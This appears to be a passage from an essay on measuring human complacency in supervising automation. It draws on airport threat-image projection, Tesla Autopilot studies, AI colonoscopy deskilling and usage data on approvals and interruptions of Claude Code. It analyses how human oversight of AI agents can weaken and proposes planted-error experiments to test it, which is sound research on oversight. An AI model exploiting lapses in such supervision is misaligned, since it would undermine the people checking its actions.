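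Planted threat images provide far more data than real threats do. If one bag in a million contains a real bomb, a screener who examines 200 bags an hour would encounter one about every 5,000 hours. With a planted image in every hundredth bag, the same screener would encounter 50 threats in 25 hours. If they detect 80 percent of these, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a screener who misses half.

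Screeners learn from planted images how to recognise a bomb, but they also learn that threats appear regularly. This may make them search more carefully for as long as the images continue, so the recorded detection rate could be much higher than the rate without planted images.

A screener who misses a planted gun also learns of the miss within seconds. Like an early wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment, this feedback may make people more careful.

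If the software draws on a small library of threat images, screeners may learn to recognise the images themselves, or a slight mismatch between the threat and the bag around it. Their scores would then rise without any improvement in their ability to find an unfamiliar bomb. Airports can test for this by adding new images and comparing how often screeners detect the new and old ones.

Screeners may also learn that a threat on the screen is almost certainly a test. In the example above, planted items outnumber real bombs by 10,000 to one. A screener who is used to the software revealing every threat as artificial could react casually to a real one and lose vital seconds. Supervisors can reduce this risk by requiring the same first steps for every threat until the software shows whether it was planted.

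Planted items may also encourage false alarms. If pressing the key has no downside for screeners and may reveal a test item, they have an incentive to press it often, which would send more harmless bags for searching.

Detection of planted threats measures complacency about automation only when software first marks suspicious items and the screener has to check its work. Without the software, the screener has no agent to supervise. The airport could plant threats that the software leaves unmarked. If screeners find 80 percent of these with the software off and 50 percent with it on, the software has made them miss more. The experimenter would also need to record where and how long they looked, to show that they checked too little rather than being distracted by marks elsewhere in the bag.

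### Drivers and doctors

Drivers who use partial automation on public roads have to monitor it constantly, but records of when automated driving ended give only indirect evidence of whether they do. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites an analysis of 14,525 such occasions over six years. The leading cause was the vehicle's misjudgement of its own or other objects' position and path. Such records include the times when a driver noticed a problem and took over, but not the times that matter for complacency, when a driver should have taken over and did not.

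Nordhoff interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot, most of whom also had the beta version of its more advanced Full Self-Driving system. They said they switched the automation off when they expected it to fail, when it braked or steered strangely, or when passengers were uncomfortable. Some used new software only briefly, to find its limits, or stopped using it for a while after an update. These drivers seem to have adjusted their supervision to the situation, which people can rarely do in laboratory experiments where failures are random.

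The interviews also contained 19 mentions of the car switching itself off because the driver had failed to monitor it, and six of it doing so even though the driver was paying attention. These figures cannot be used to calculate a rate of complacency. Nordhoff's software counted a mention whenever two key terms occurred within ten words of each other, so one driver could contribute several. The participants were also unusual, since Nordhoff recruited them mainly from online Tesla communities, 91 percent were men, and 30 percent worked as engineers.

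A more basic problem with self-reports is that people may not know how well they are monitoring. Nordhoff describes another study in which drivers using partial automation did more unrelated activities over time, according to both observation and their own reports. Yet the same drivers said that they trusted the system more and focused more on the road. They could have been right about their focus if the automation freed attention for both the road and other activities.

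A car can monitor the driver, but each method measures something slightly different from attention. A sensor in the steering wheel detects force, which a driver can apply without watching the road, and Nordhoff notes that some drivers have manipulated the wheel to seem attentive. A camera can detect where the driver is looking, but people sometimes look at a hazard without noticing it. A driver who responds promptly to each warning may have learned to satisfy the monitor rather than watch the traffic. Researchers should therefore record what drivers do between warnings as well as how quickly they react to them.

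A Polish colonoscopy study shows how using AI can affect people even when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres introduced software that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

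The decline could be a loss of skill or a habit of relying on the software to direct attention. It resembles the 1992 experiment, in which people accustomed to constant automation still detected fewer faults after it had stopped working. But the doctors had no AI to check in these examinations, so the decline is not complacency in the strict sense. The study also did not randomly assign when doctors used the software, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. A direct test of whether doctors check the software would examine procedures in which it was running and missed a growth, and a second doctor would review the recordings to establish what was visible.

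### People who supervise software agents

Ordinary use of software agents now produces detailed records of how people supervise them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands for its user. By default, the user has to approve each action, but can let the agent act without asking and can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use these controls, with data from millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's developer interface.

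The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the change with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

The 40 percent figure applies after roughly 750 sessions. The agent's longest periods of independent work have also grown. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the top users let the agent run for more than 40 minutes.

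Experienced users let the agent act without permission twice as often as beginners, which could be a sign of complacency. Their interruptions make that less certain, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in strategy as users gain experience, from approving each action before it happens to letting the agent work and intervening when something seems wrong.

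People may also rely on an agent more because it has proved reliable. A programmer who has seen the agent write hundreds of correct tests may sensibly stop approving each test but still check changes to a payment system. Anthropic argues that models can handle more freedom than people give them in practice, which would make some additional reliance reasonable. But Anthropic sells the product, and a model that can complete a task may still have a high rate of harmful errors along the way.

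The company also points out that part of the change may occur because users need time to discover automatic approval and decide how they like to work. A person who turns it on in the second month has not become complacent if they would have done so on the first day had they known about it.

The comparison could also reflect who keeps using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the agent, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically, so the rate rises from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their behaviour. Following the same people from their first session would remove this problem. Their tasks and the agent's abilities might still change, so researchers would need to compare similar tasks done with the same version of the model.

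Manual approval is also a poor measure of checking. A beginner may press "yes" at every prompt without reading it, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off may read every change as it appears.

Interruptions need the same caution, because people also interrupt an agent to add an instruction or change their minds. In an invented example, the agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 40 are wrong:

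| User | Steps interrupted | Wrong steps among them | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 20 | 50% |
| Experienced and attentive | 90 | 32 | 80% |
| Experienced and inattentive | 90 | 10 | 25% |

The two experienced users interrupt at the same rate, which is higher than the beginner's, but one catches far more errors than the beginner and the other far fewer. Researchers cannot use Anthropic's totals to tell the two experienced users apart without a record of which steps were wrong.

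Switching from approving actions to interrupting them carries a risk even if the user stays attentive, because an interruption usually comes after the action has begun. The delay makes little difference when the agent writes a clumsy function, which the user can undo. But if the agent deletes a database or sends a confidential file, the harm may be complete before the user has read the command. How much prior approval a task needs therefore depends on how often errors occur and whether they are visible and reversible, and a monitoring benchmark for agents should include all three.

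A company could test these explanations by having programmers work on a copy of its software, where mistakes can do no damage. For the first few weeks, it would randomly assign each programmer an agent whose changes contained planted errors at either a low or a high rate. After that, everyone would get the same errors at the same rate. The company would record which changes each person opened and approved, when they interrupted the agent, and which errors they caught. If people who had worked with the more reliable agent opened fewer changes at first but adjusted after one or two errors, they would be relying on experience. If they went on approving unread changes while the errors accumulated, complacency would be the better explanation. If they approved changes automatically but still stopped most of the harmful ones in time, that would support Anthropic's account of a change in strategy.
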